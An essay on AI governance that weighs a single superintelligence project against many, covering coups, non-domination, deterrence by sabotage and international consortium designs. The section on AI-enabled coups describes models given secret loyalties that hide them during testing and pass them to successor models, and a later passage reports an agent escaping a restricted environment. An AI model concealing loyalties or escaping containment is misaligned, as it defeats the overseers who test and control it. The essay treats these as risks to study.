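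Evans and colleagues are probably right that regulators will need AI to oversee AI. But a court can restrain a government because officials have to obey its rulings, and a court's AI would need similar backing. They say little about who would choose its values, or what would happen if the executive ignored its findings. They also warn that policies against a monolithic superintelligence may target something that will never exist. That is a reason to prepare for other possibilities as well, but it hardly justifies ignoring the risk of a monolithic superintelligence.

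James Evans had earlier co-written *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), which is more concerned with what people should build. It criticises "actually existing AI", meaning the programme then followed by OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook, for three commitments: competing with human abilities, making machines autonomous, and centralising money and decisions. The paper treats centralisation as a consequence of the other two, because developers who judge a machine by how much it does without people have a reason to put more resources into the machine and involve fewer people in making it. Its example is a billion dollars that Microsoft invested through OpenAI in the language model GPT-3, which about 150 people worked on. The paper estimates that the ratio of money to staff was roughly that of Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, in 1975.

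Siddarth and colleagues would rather fund "digital plurality", a range of technologies that complement people, let them take part in setting goals, and build on one another. Their examples include Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy. They also praise AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins. Computers were already better than people at this task, and the results help medical researchers instead of replacing them.

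The paper also described autonomous intelligence that surpasses humans as an unpersuasive and even implausible goal. The general-purpose models of 2026 have made that judgement out of date, but the objection to concentrated control does not depend on it and probably matters more if the technology works.

### One quantity or many?

Part of the disagreement is about what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes realists, who think intelligence is a single capacity found in all intelligent systems, from pluralists, who think it is a collection of abilities that no common scale can measure. Many researchers hold views between these two.

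A well-known realist definition of intelligence, by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, gives an agent π the score Υ(π) = Σ w_μ V_μ^π. Here V_μ^π is how well the agent achieves its goals in environment μ, w_μ is the weight given to that environment, and the sum runs over all environments. Suppose there are only two environments, mathematics and household repairs. System A scores 0.9 in mathematics and 0.3 in repairs, while system B scores 0.6 and 0.7. With equal weights, B scores higher overall, at 0.65 to A's 0.60. If mathematics gets 80% of the weight, A scores higher, at 0.78 to B's 0.62.

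A realist would say that some weights are better justified than others, while a pluralist would say that choosing them means deciding which abilities matter. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that this choice is partly political and ethical, because calling something intelligent both describes and praises it. They also discuss *g*, the general factor that psychologists infer because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single underlying ability could explain this pattern, but so could other combinations of causes.

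Oldenburg and colleagues give the example of desert ants, which find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. This works well in a featureless desert but would be disastrous in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. Pluralists conclude that there is no best way to navigate. Realists reply that both methods are approximate solutions to one problem, finding a good path under uncertainty. Similarly, when larger models improve on many tests at once, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists suspect that the training data contained enough patterns to cover the tests. One difficulty for pluralism is that if every successful adaptation counts as a form of intelligence, the word no longer distinguishes anything.

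This dispute does little to settle whether future AI will be one system or many. A realist could expect many systems, since Legg and Hutter's formula can score a network of agents as easily as a single model. One model can also contain many unrelated skills, so a pluralist could expect a single system.

### General models have absorbed many specialists

The strongest evidence against the prediction is that one general model has often replaced many specialised ones. Drexler thought developers would, or easily could, build largely separate systems for translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and computer security. But a single large language model can translate, summarise documents, write code and answer medical questions. Developers used to train separate models for many of these tasks.

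*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post by someone who had discussed the model with Drexler at length, gave reasons to expect one general system instead of many specialised services. People use mostly the same mental faculties for different tasks. If many services need similar faculties, it is probably more efficient to build them once, in a system that can quickly learn new tasks. The post added that systems trained as a whole were already outperforming systems whose parts humans had designed.

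Some of the evidence for a patchwork is also out of date. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not reliably complete software tasks that would take a person three hours. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time, at least where the answers could be checked. A general-purpose agent with a search tool and somewhere to run code can now do all four jobs in the financial report. As single models get closer to AGI, a patchwork of less general agents becomes less likely to get there first.

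Some researchers still favour specialised models. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose "societies" of small expert models. For a question about a new drug, a small general model would send the legal and biochemical parts to different experts and combine their answers. They argue that large language models reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and coding, where rigorous formal structures already exist. The experts would learn from carefully chosen data and from explicit representations of their field, such as networks of linked facts. Only the relevant experts would run, which would save energy and might let the whole society fit on a phone.

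Specialised models such as AlphaFold have a clear advantage on some scientific problems. The argument that specialised models cost less could also hold even if a large general model gave better answers. But AI companies now sell general models in several sizes, so the cheaper alternative to a large general model is often a smaller one rather than a specialised model.

Drexler's recent writing takes account of general models. In his online series *AI Prospects*, he argued in 2025 that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". For example, a general model might talk to the user and plan the work, while cheaper models and tools carried out parts of it. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later essay in the series, calls AI "a resource, not a thing" and reports that systems with several components have become dominant. This fairly describes many AI products in 2026, but it is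 a weaker claim than the original prediction, because most of such a system's general ability can come from the model at its centre.

### When every agent is the same model

A network of copies of one model, all run by one company, is centralised in both design and control. Tomašev and colleagues note that copies are less likely to have conflicting aims, but the safety case for many systems depends on the systems being different from one another. Drexler considers diversity essential for independent checks, and a copy reviewing another copy's plan may well miss the same mistake.

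The same problem could undermine the checks that Evans and colleagues propose. Suppose a labour department and the company it audits rent their AI from the same developer. The department can give its AI different instructions, but the developer still decides how both models are trained and when they change. Requiring auditors to use another developer's model would help.

By late 2026, a developer could run a large team of agents from a single model. Several American and Chinese developers did offer competing models, but these were mostly generalists, so the result looked more like several rival candidates for AGI than a patchwork of specialists.

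### Could one integrated agent do better?

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* presents a dilemma for any plan based on limited services. Services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks also do not divide neatly. Writing the post, for example, required keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and constantly revising it. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the post, unless they shared almost everything.

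Dividing the work might also not prevent an agent from emerging. Something has to choose and combine the services, and doing this well for any new task would require broad knowledge and long-term planning. An overseer with its own goals could use all the services to pursue them. Competition would also push companies towards creating an agent. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, a company has little reason to keep one. The company might then join its AI systems together and tell them to maximise shareholder value.

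Drexler expects much less pressure to hand over strategic decisions. Human guidance helps a service meet its client's needs, so removing it would not necessarily make the service more competitive. He also points out that combining every ability in one self-modifying agent does not make any of them easier to build, and makes the agent harder to align.

The models of 2026 partly support each side. According to *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Drexler expected little demand for unified AIs that carry out large tasks by themselves. That was wrong, since companies now pay for agents that work towards a goal for hours. But these agents usually work on assigned jobs, and their developers still train new versions in a separate process, much as Drexler described. AI helps by writing code and running experiments, which is closer to Drexler's automated research than to a machine that redesigns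 itself.

The recommendation could still hold even if integrated agents prove more capable, but someone would then have to stop people from building them. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* argues that a world of services would be significantly less likely to end in catastrophe, but predicts that unified agents will eventually overtake it and doubts that global coordination would stop them. Drexler hopes that advanced services would make such agents easier to understand and contain. Either way, keeping general intelligence spread across many systems might require an authority that can stop anyone from building a dominant agent, which is one of the jobs Bostrom wanted a singleton to do.

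## The case against giving anyone that much power

An authority able to stop everyone else from building a dominant AI would need enormous power. Some critics think it would be wrong for one party to have that much power, even if it meant well and never misused it. Others point out that the party people chose might not keep the power, because insiders, governments and rival states would all have strong reasons to take it or destroy it.

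### Power that nobody agreed to

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argues the first point in *AI Centralization and the One Ring*, published in September 2024. The title refers to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings* that lets its maker dominate the world and corrupts those who try to use it for good. The essay is deliberately one-sided. Cotton-Barratt accepts that a single project may be inevitable, or even the best option, but would have more trust in a decision to pursue one if the people deciding understood its problems.

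Cotton-Barratt thinks there is something wrong with a project gaining enough power to take over the world, whatever it intends to do next. Every other country, company and person would lose most of their say over the future, perhaps very suddenly. Many might be happy with the results, but the project would still have acted without their agreement. Cotton-Barratt considers it legitimate to gain influence by persuading people or selling them things. People can refuse to be persuaded or to buy, but they couldn't refuse a project with a decisive strategic advantage.

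This distinction is less clear than it looks. An AI company could reach a dominant position by selling popular services and spending the profits on better models. Every sale would be voluntary, but everyone else would end up just as powerless. Critics who object to that outcome need an argument about the power itself as well as one about how the company got it.

Cotton-Barratt thinks a project run by a large coalition of countries would be better, but that it would still need citizens' support and preferably their oversight. That would be hard to arrange if AI went from useful to overwhelming within months. A slower transition would leave more time, and AI might help people reach an agreement.

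Some critics make the same complaint about today's companies. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses them of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but objects that restricting access for safety lets a handful of private companies decide who can work on the most advanced AI. Konwinski would prefer a publicly minded research community with enough resources to compete with those companies.

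### Living under a kind master

Cotton-Barratt argues that if one organisation controls this much power, everyone else "lives at their sufferance". This may be bad even if the organisation is benevolent, just as it is bad to be a slave with a benevolent master. The comparison comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who developed the idea of freedom as non-domination in *Republicanism* (1997). For Pettit, one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices without having to take account of the other's interests or opinions.

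Non-domination differs from the more familiar idea that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. Suppose a master gives a slave an order on only one day in a thousand. By the familiar definition, the slave is almost completely free, and would be entirely free if the orders stopped. Pettit would call the slave unfree in both cases, because the master could give orders at any time. The slave also has to keep the master in a good mood, and has no protection if the master dies and a crueller heir takes over.

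On this view, the holder of the only superintelligence would dominate everyone else even while curing their diseases and leaving them alone. The same worry applies to the almost undetectable singleton that Bostrom hopes for. People might not notice it for years, but they would be free in Pettit's sense only if they could challenge its decisions and change how it worked.

Pettit objects only to some kinds of power, however. A tax inspector who must follow laws that citizens can contest interferes with people without dominating them. A democratic world republic might therefore be acceptable if its citizens really could restrain it. The objection is much stronger against a private company or a government that answers to nobody.

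Thomas Simpson raised a philosophical problem for non-domination in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). If people are unfree whenever others are able to interfere with them, nobody is free, because most of the population could always combine against any individual. Similarly, if five companies held superintelligence, they could agree to rule everyone else together. A defender of Pettit could reply that five companies would first have to reach an agreement and keep it, whereas a lone holder would only have to decide. This seems right, but it makes domination a matter of degree. Critics of a single system would then need to show that a conspiracy among several holders was unlikely, and could not rely on the principle alone.

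Other things besides freedom are also at stake. The argument shows that a benevolent monopoly has a serious drawback, which its supporters need to weigh against the disaster they hope to avoid.

### Why a good holder might not stay good

Cotton-Barratt gives several reasons why even a well-meaning holder might use the power badly. Competition forces a company to pay some attention to what its customers want, but a monopoly can ignore them. The holder would also have little incentive to share power, even if sharing would be best for the world, because keeping the power preserves the option of sharing it later, and this would be just as true every year. It might also commit humanity to its own idea of a good future before people with other ideas could argue about it.

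That much power would also tend to corrupt whoever held it. Cotton-Barratt argues that people are decent partly because others reward decency and punish its absence. Others can often see through pretence, so becoming decent tends to be easier than faking it. Someone with enough power no longer depends on those rewards. Friends and employees stop giving them bad news, so the powerful person's picture of the world becomes less accurate. People who do slightly unethical things to gain power may also find excuses for them, and then for worse things.

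The same explanation could apply to organisations. It suggests that choosing a virtuous leader would not be enough, because the job would remove some of the pressures that kept the leader virtuous. If the main problem were that ruthless people tend to win power, choosing leaders carefully would help much more. Cotton-Barratt thinks both problems exist, and adds that an organisation likely to gain great power may attract people who want to control it.

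This theory is plausible but has little direct evidence. Cotton-Barratt describes it as a current view, formed by thinking the question through and asking language models about the main theories. The essay also includes the counterpoint that someone with absolute power would at least no longer need to do unethical things to get it. Many rulers were cruel once in power, but it is hard to tell how many were cruel already, and none of them had absolute power over the whole world.

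Cotton-Barratt's comparison with AI alignment is more persuasive. People would not trust control of the universe to any AI they know how to build. They should not trust it to a randomly chosen human either, since a significant fraction would probably do terrible things. Human society works fairly well anyway because people have roughly similar amounts of power, and they influence and depend on one another. A plan to align AI with one person's intentions removes that person from this arrangement, which had made people reasonably safe.

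Cotton-Barratt argues that three such projects would have two advantages over one. They would compete to sell AI services, which would make the rest of the world more capable and better able to demand evidence that the systems were safe. They could also punish one another for behaving badly. But three projects could collude, and so much power would still be held by very few organisations.

### Altman's trillion AIs

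Sam Altman raised a related objection in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), an October podcast interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison. Altman said he would much rather have "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than one AI with an IQ of a trillion. In Parekh's summary of the argument, society is remarkably robust despite its flaws because many people collaborate and keep one another in check. Altman had worried that AI was heading towards one centralised mind, but teams of agents now seemed more promising to him.

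In Huxiu's *山姆·奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a condensed Chinese transcript of the interview, Altman makes the point in more political terms. He rejects a future in which ordinary people live on a basic income and watch a small group in a few square miles of San Francisco decide where humanity goes. When Collison asked whether models with competing incentives could monitor one another, Altman called the idea promising and guessed that teams of agents would have different safety properties from single models.

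Altman had been making similar arguments for months. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* summarises a keynote in which he warned that centralising power risked ruin. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports his argument that fear of losing control of AI could itself concentrate power, because frightened people may be willing to trade a lot of liberty for safety. In September he described avoiding both dangers as a "narrow middle path" (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*).

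Altman's position partly goes against his interests as OpenAI's chief executive, because OpenAI is among the few organisations that might end up holding a single superintelligence. But OpenAI also sells access to AI, so a world with a trillion AIs would have many paying customers, and a government that backed a single project might choose a rival to run it. Wheatley reads the August remarks as aimed at Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Parekh notes that the October interview appeared the same week Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public.

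OpenAI's conduct gives mixed evidence of how seriously it takes the objection. Its most powerful models are closed, so outsiders cannot download and run them. Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026) reports that Altman told staff he opposed a monopoly by one company and preferred international oversight, but that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind its competitors while it waited for everyone to agree. However, OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September after an agent escaped from a restricted environment. Constantin quotes the company as saying that this came "at a real competitive cost". In November, OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence that would apply to every laboratory, but its proposal leaves out who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

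The objection has a gap, because one owner can hold any number of AIs. If a trillion AIs all ran in OpenAI's data centres, OpenAI could retrain them or switch them off. People, by contrast, can check one another because no company owns them all. Altman made a related point in the interview. He said that if one company can spend $100,000 on computing power for a task and its competitor only $10,000, the result is obvious, so society will have to think about who gets how much. A trillion AIs would prevent a small group from deciding everything only if many independent parties owned the AIs and the computers they ran on.

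### Capture from within

Even if the right people ran a single project at first, someone inside it might seize control. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to take over a country. It considers systems that surpass top human experts at the skills most useful for seizing power, including strategic planning, weapons development and cyberattacks. According to Forethought's summary, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

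Their most important point is that AI could remove the need for other people's cooperation. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse, delay or warn someone. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each of whom independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Real commanders watch one another, so one open refusal might encourage more. If the plotter could replace the commanders with 20 copies of an AI loyal only to the plotter, the coup would no longer depend on people who might refuse.

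The loyalty could also be secret. An AI might appear to serve a government or company while really serving one person, and its makers could design it to hide this during tests. Davidson and colleagues worry that such a loyalty could spread once AI does most AI research. A project leader might secretly make one generation of models loyal, and those models might then build the same loyalty into the next. An army might later buy a descendant of these models, and the people checking it might not know that anything was wrong.

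Finally, a few people could have AI capabilities that nobody else can match. Davidson and colleagues worry that senior officials in a project or a government could use superhuman planning and persuasion to build up their power until they can stage a coup. This could happen if one project got far ahead of the rest of the world, or if a few people inside a project could use its best models without the usual restrictions. A single project would almost certainly be that far ahead, and it would need strict internal rules to prevent unrestricted use by a few insiders.

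These dangers can make each other worse. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hide a secret loyalty, and outsiders with weaker systems might be unable to find it. Automation would also make the project easier to seize, because a fully automated laboratory would keep working for whoever gave the orders. If armed officials took over an AI laboratory today, its researchers could resign and leave them with buildings, computers and models that would soon be out of date.

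An obvious reply is that modern states already have something close to a monopoly on force, and many of their citizens are still free. A state can have that much power without becoming a dictatorship if courts, elections and a free press restrain the people who run it. It is not clear why an AI project under similar restraints should be more dangerous than an army.

But those restraints depend on cooperation that AI could replace. Soldiers enforce the government's monopoly on force and sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments need taxes from people who work, so a general strike can threaten them. People can also leave for another country. A government with loyal AI soldiers and an automated economy could ignore refusals and strikes, and if it controlled the whole world, nobody could leave. The record of free states is therefore only weak evidence about a state that no longer needed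 its people.

AI soldiers could also make coups harder. Some human soldiers obey illegal orders out of fear or ambition, but an AI that had reliably learned to refuse such orders might refuse every time. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends that every AI system a military uses be required to have strong safeguards against taking part in coups. With such safeguards, the 20 copies in the example would all refuse. This might protect a country better than human consciences do, as long as nobody could secretly retrain the AI.

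### Could a constitution bind a single project?

As remedies, Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with a range of outside parties. They say governments should adopt principles for their own use of AI, increase their oversight of the leading projects, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

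A single project could adopt most of these measures, as well as a written constitution that divided authority among its managers, the government and outside judges. Cotton-Barratt considers the design of such an institution extremely important, and stresses that nobody in it should have too much control over who else gets power. Otherwise one person could fill every important post with supporters, and the checks would not work in practice.

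If there were only one project, a government could not buy from several independent suppliers. It could not use a competitor's AI to check a model for hidden loyalties, or switch to another supplier if it found any. This is partly why Hadshar and Davidson lean against centralising Western AI development.

A constitution also needs someone strong enough to enforce it. Courts can restrain a president because officials and soldiers usually side with the court when the two conflict. If the project's AI had taken over those jobs, the judges would need the people they were supposed to restrain to enforce their rulings. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that power-seeking people in positions of authority might remove safeguards that became inconvenient.

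The designers could build the constitution into the AI itself, for example by training it to reject major orders unless several independent bodies approved them. This would be harder to ignore than a document, but whoever controlled the training of the next version could remove the requirement. The constitution would therefore have to govern training as well as use, and outsiders would need a way to check that the running model was the one they had approved. A constitution could work, but it would need to be in force before the project became stronger than the people enforcing it.

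### More holders, more possible usurpers

Spreading power gives more people a chance to abuse it. 80,000 Hours recommends sharing AI capabilities widely because this creates checks and balances, but adds that wide distribution carries its own risks.

With more holders of advanced AI, there are more who might try to seize total power, so the checks between them must be strong enough to offset that added risk. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of trying, and a lone holder who tries always succeeds. With one holder, the risk of a takeover is 5%. With five independent holders, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Five holders are therefore safer than one only if the others stop the attempt more than about 78% of the time.

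The calculation leaves out how rivals affect a holder's choices. A holder who expects rivals to resist may never try to seize power, which favours having more holders. A holder who fears that a rival is about to seize power may strike first, which favours having fewer. The calculation also leaves out that five companies could have similar leaders or answer to the same government, so they would not be fully independent. Spreading power works best if the holders can defend themselves and none of them can win by moving first. It is much less attractive if one holder could do irreversible harm before the others reacted, so advocates of wide access such as Ramez Naam have to argue that defence can keep up with attack.

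If one of five AGI holders seized power, the outcome would be roughly as bad as if a lone holder had abused it. But if nobody tried, people would have alternatives under five holders, whereas under one they would still depend on a single organisation's goodwill. For anyone who cares about non-domination, this is a reason to prefer several holders even if the risk of a takeover is the same.

### Pressure from a government

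A company that owned the only superintelligence would still have offices, employees and computers inside some country, and that country's government could pressure it. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives some idea of how this might work, although Anthropic is one of several leading companies and its models are not superintelligent.

The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the dispute began when Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger national security. This label can cost a company far more than one contract, because other businesses that work with the government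 may have to avoid its products.

The courts disagreed about whether this was legal. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), describes two cases under different laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

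Critics of concentrated power can argue from the case that a promise by an AI company's founders is weak protection against misuse, because a government can punish the company for trying to limit what its models do. If there were only one advanced AI, the government would want it even more and would probably apply more pressure. A company's refusal to build autonomous weapons matters more when nobody else can build them, but the government is also less likely to accept the refusal for that reason.

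The government was also worried about concentrated power, and the majority in the appeals court accepted its argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. An army that relied on one company's AI would be vulnerable if the company could change how the AI behaved. That argument would be much stronger against a company that held the only superintelligence, because the army would have no other supplier. Either the company would have power over the state or the state would have to take control of the company, and either outcome would leave one party with more power than before.

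The case also shows that legal checks can work, at least partly. Anthropic went on operating, took the government to court and won one of the two rulings. But it could do this only because the government obeyed the courts, and a government that already controlled a superintelligence might feel less need to obey them.

### Sabotage by rivals

Foreign governments would have reason to attack a single project before it succeeded. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the threat of such attacks could deter any country from trying to dominate the world with AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

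The theory starts with one country coming close to superintelligence while a rival watches. If the project succeeded, that country could gain a decisive advantage, and if it lost control of its AI, the disaster might spread beyond its borders. The rival would have a reason to stop the project in either case. Hendrycks and colleagues describe possible responses ranging from spying and covert interference to open attacks on the data centres. They think sabotage would often be possible because large AI facilities are hard to hide and easy to damage. A country that expected sabotage might decide not to bid for dominance.

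The rival's incentive to sabotage the project can be written as an inequality. Let p be the chance that the project gives its owner dominance and q the chance that it escapes control, and suppose the rival would lose L in either case. If sabotage works with probability s and the rival loses C through retaliation and other damage, sabotage makes sense when s(p + q)L > C. For example, if p is 20%, q is 10%, s is 50% and L is 100, the rival should sabotage the project whenever C is below 15.

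This complicates the safety argument for a single project. Better safety work reduces q, but it may increase p, because a country that can control its superintelligence is better able to use it against others. If q fell from 10% to zero and p rose from 20% to 30%, the rival would have as much reason to attack as before. A safer project would only calm a rival that feared an accident more than conquest.

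This kind of deterrence might not be stable. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an unmistakable attack, but here the rival has to act before the project succeeds. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they cannot show that researchers have found a much better training method. If AI improved very quickly, a rival might notice too late. A rival that overestimated the danger might attack a harmless project. Sabotage might delay a project by only a few weeks, or start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments make clear in advance what they would respond to and how, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

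Having several projects would not remove the danger. A rival might fear American dominance whether one American company was ahead or five, although stopping five would mean damaging more sites. As with theft, a single project would be a more tempting target but easier to defend. The rival's decision depends mainly on whether it expects to be at the mercy of whoever wins. A country that wanted to build the only superintelligence without being attacked would have to convince its rivals that it could not use the system against them, and they would be unlikely to believe this unless they had some control over it.

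## Arrangements between one and many

Rivals could have some control over an AI system without building it. Training a model, running it, selling access to it and shutting it down are separate jobs, and different parties can do them. For example, an American company might train a model that runs partly in Japanese data centres and that the Canadian government can shut down. An arrangement can therefore fall between one and many, by giving one job to a single organisation and dividing the rest among several.

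### Altman's three endgames

In an October talk reported by The Information, Sam Altman described three proposals for developing superintelligence safely. According to Huxiu, he thinks OpenAI must decide within a year which one to promote.

Altman prefers an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. Companies would keep building their own models, but above a certain capability they would have to admit inspectors and accept safety restrictions. He first proposed this in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. The agency they proposed could track computing power and energy use to find the largest projects. They also wanted people around the world to set the limits on AI systems democratically,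 but admitted they did not know how to arrange this. The October talk did not specify whether inspectors could examine unreleased models or delay a release.

Altman calls another option the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Years ago, Hassabis suggested an AI version of CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European countries fund together. The leading AI laboratories would merge, or do their most advanced research through one body that supplied models to the participating countries. The companies would have to agree on who led the new institution, and Huxiu expects their struggle for power to continue inside it. In July 2026, Hassabis made a much milder proposal for a standards body to which companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.

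In the "Eliezer plan", named after Eliezer Yudkowsky, one company develops AI that can improve itself, becomes overwhelmingly rich and uses its wealth to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) quotes Altman's verdict: "Obviously I think that one's terrible." The name is a little unfair, because when Yudkowsky wrote about burning all GPUs in 2022, he was illustrating how drastic an action it would take to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, and he explained that he was not recommending it.

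An inspectorate or a merger would need companies and governments to cooperate on a large scale. If the talks fail, one company could still get far enough ahead to dominate without anyone's agreement, which is the option Altman likes least.

### A satellite consortium for AGI

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of research notes, works out an international project in much more detail. It is built on the idea that America's allies need real influence over only a few decisions. The United States would make the rest, which should make the plan easier for Washington to accept and reduce bureaucracy. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites.

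Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) covers Intelsat's history. In 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that gave the Americans 60.1% of the votes. Important decisions needed another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed some European support. On matters such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so the Europeans could not block a decision forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. Intelsat hired private companies to develop the technology and reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

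The Americans got these favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped their vote at 40% and let members set up separate systems, which the interim agreements had not allowed. So a dominant country shared a monopoly and later accepted a smaller part of it. But everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought concedes that the United States might be less willing to make this bargain if its lead in AI were growing.

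Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access and a share of the equity. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade with members.

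The United States would hold 52% of the equity and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Four of the eight allies could therefore block such a decision.

However, the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. Outsiders, including companies, could buy 23% of the equity, but companies could not vote. If companies bought all 23%, only the other 77% would carry votes, and the United States, with 52% of the equity, would hold 67.5% of the votes (52/77), just over two-thirds. It could then make even the major decisions alone, unless the treaty counted non-voting shares or restored the founders' veto.

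Voting rules would also be little use if the United States seized the project once it had built AGI. Forethought would therefore put half the data centres in other countries and give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model's weights so that only six founders acting together could unlock them.

A method called Shamir's secret sharing could make this possible. In the simplest case, any two members can recover a secret number. The project draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each member a different point on the line. Any two points are enough to find the line and therefore the number, but a single point is consistent with every possible number. To require six members, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine. The method protects stored weights better than weights in use,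 because a data centre has to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls the building might then be able to copy it.

Forethought admits that the United States might not accept the kill switches. A milder version would let each founder destroy only its own chips, but then Canada could not shut down a data centre in Texas. The allies have some bargaining power because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that nobody can currently replace. But this power would weaken once the United States had enough chips.

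The series also includes a narrower proposal, in which the international project would restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially automated AI research. This would leave much more AI development open to anyone, including AI for forecasting or ethical deliberation, but Forethought is unsure whether it is technically feasible. A general model that writes excellent software is already useful for AI research, so the two capabilities may be hard to separate.

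Forethought calls the series work in progress and does not plan to pursue it further. Forethought tentatively prefers an international project to an American government project, regulated private companies or a project led by the United Nations. It has become more hesitant about the proposal since writing it, partly because it now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment.

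### One trainer, many sellers

A single Western project could also have less power if it did little besides train models. It would handle pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, and test the resulting models for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products and compete for customers. The law would ban the project from selling AI services, so it could not charge the public monopoly prices or use its profits to influence politics. Western companies could not race each other to train larger models, although a race with China could continue.

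The trainer would still be allowed to build AI agents for its own research, and if those agents improved quickly, it could get far ahead of everyone else without selling anything. It could also give the original model a hidden loyalty that survived in every company's products.

The boundary between training and selling is also hard to draw. Developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning after pre-training, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. If the sellers could do this on a large scale, they could race one another at that stage, but otherwise they would depend on the trainer for most improvements.

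A less drastic option would leave development with the existing companies but encourage investors from many countries to buy shares in them. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public. Foreign investment would spread the profits, but small foreign shareholders would have little influence over a company and even less over the government of the country where it operates.

| Arrangement | Who trains | Who runs or sells | Who can stop it | What remains a single point of control |
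| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International inspectorate | Several companies | The same companies | Inspectors, if governments give them the power | The safety rules |
| Merged laboratory | The merged laboratory | The laboratory and the countries it supplies | Its governing body | Training and the supply of models |
| One dominant company | The company | The company | Nobody outside it | Almost everything |
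| Intelsat for AGI | Companies that the project hires | The project, with paid access for others | Each founder, if the kill switches work | Permission to train; the American majority |
| One trainer, many sellers | A restricted project | Several companies | The trainer and its government | The original model |

### Checks that a project could remove

Like a constitution for a single project, most of these arrangements work only while the project and its host government respect the rules. A rival with its own models and chips can check the project without asking permission, and that difference should matter to anyone who values non-domination.

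Nuclear inspection also depends on the inspected country's consent. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency could warn other governments but could not force North Korea to let its inspectors stay.

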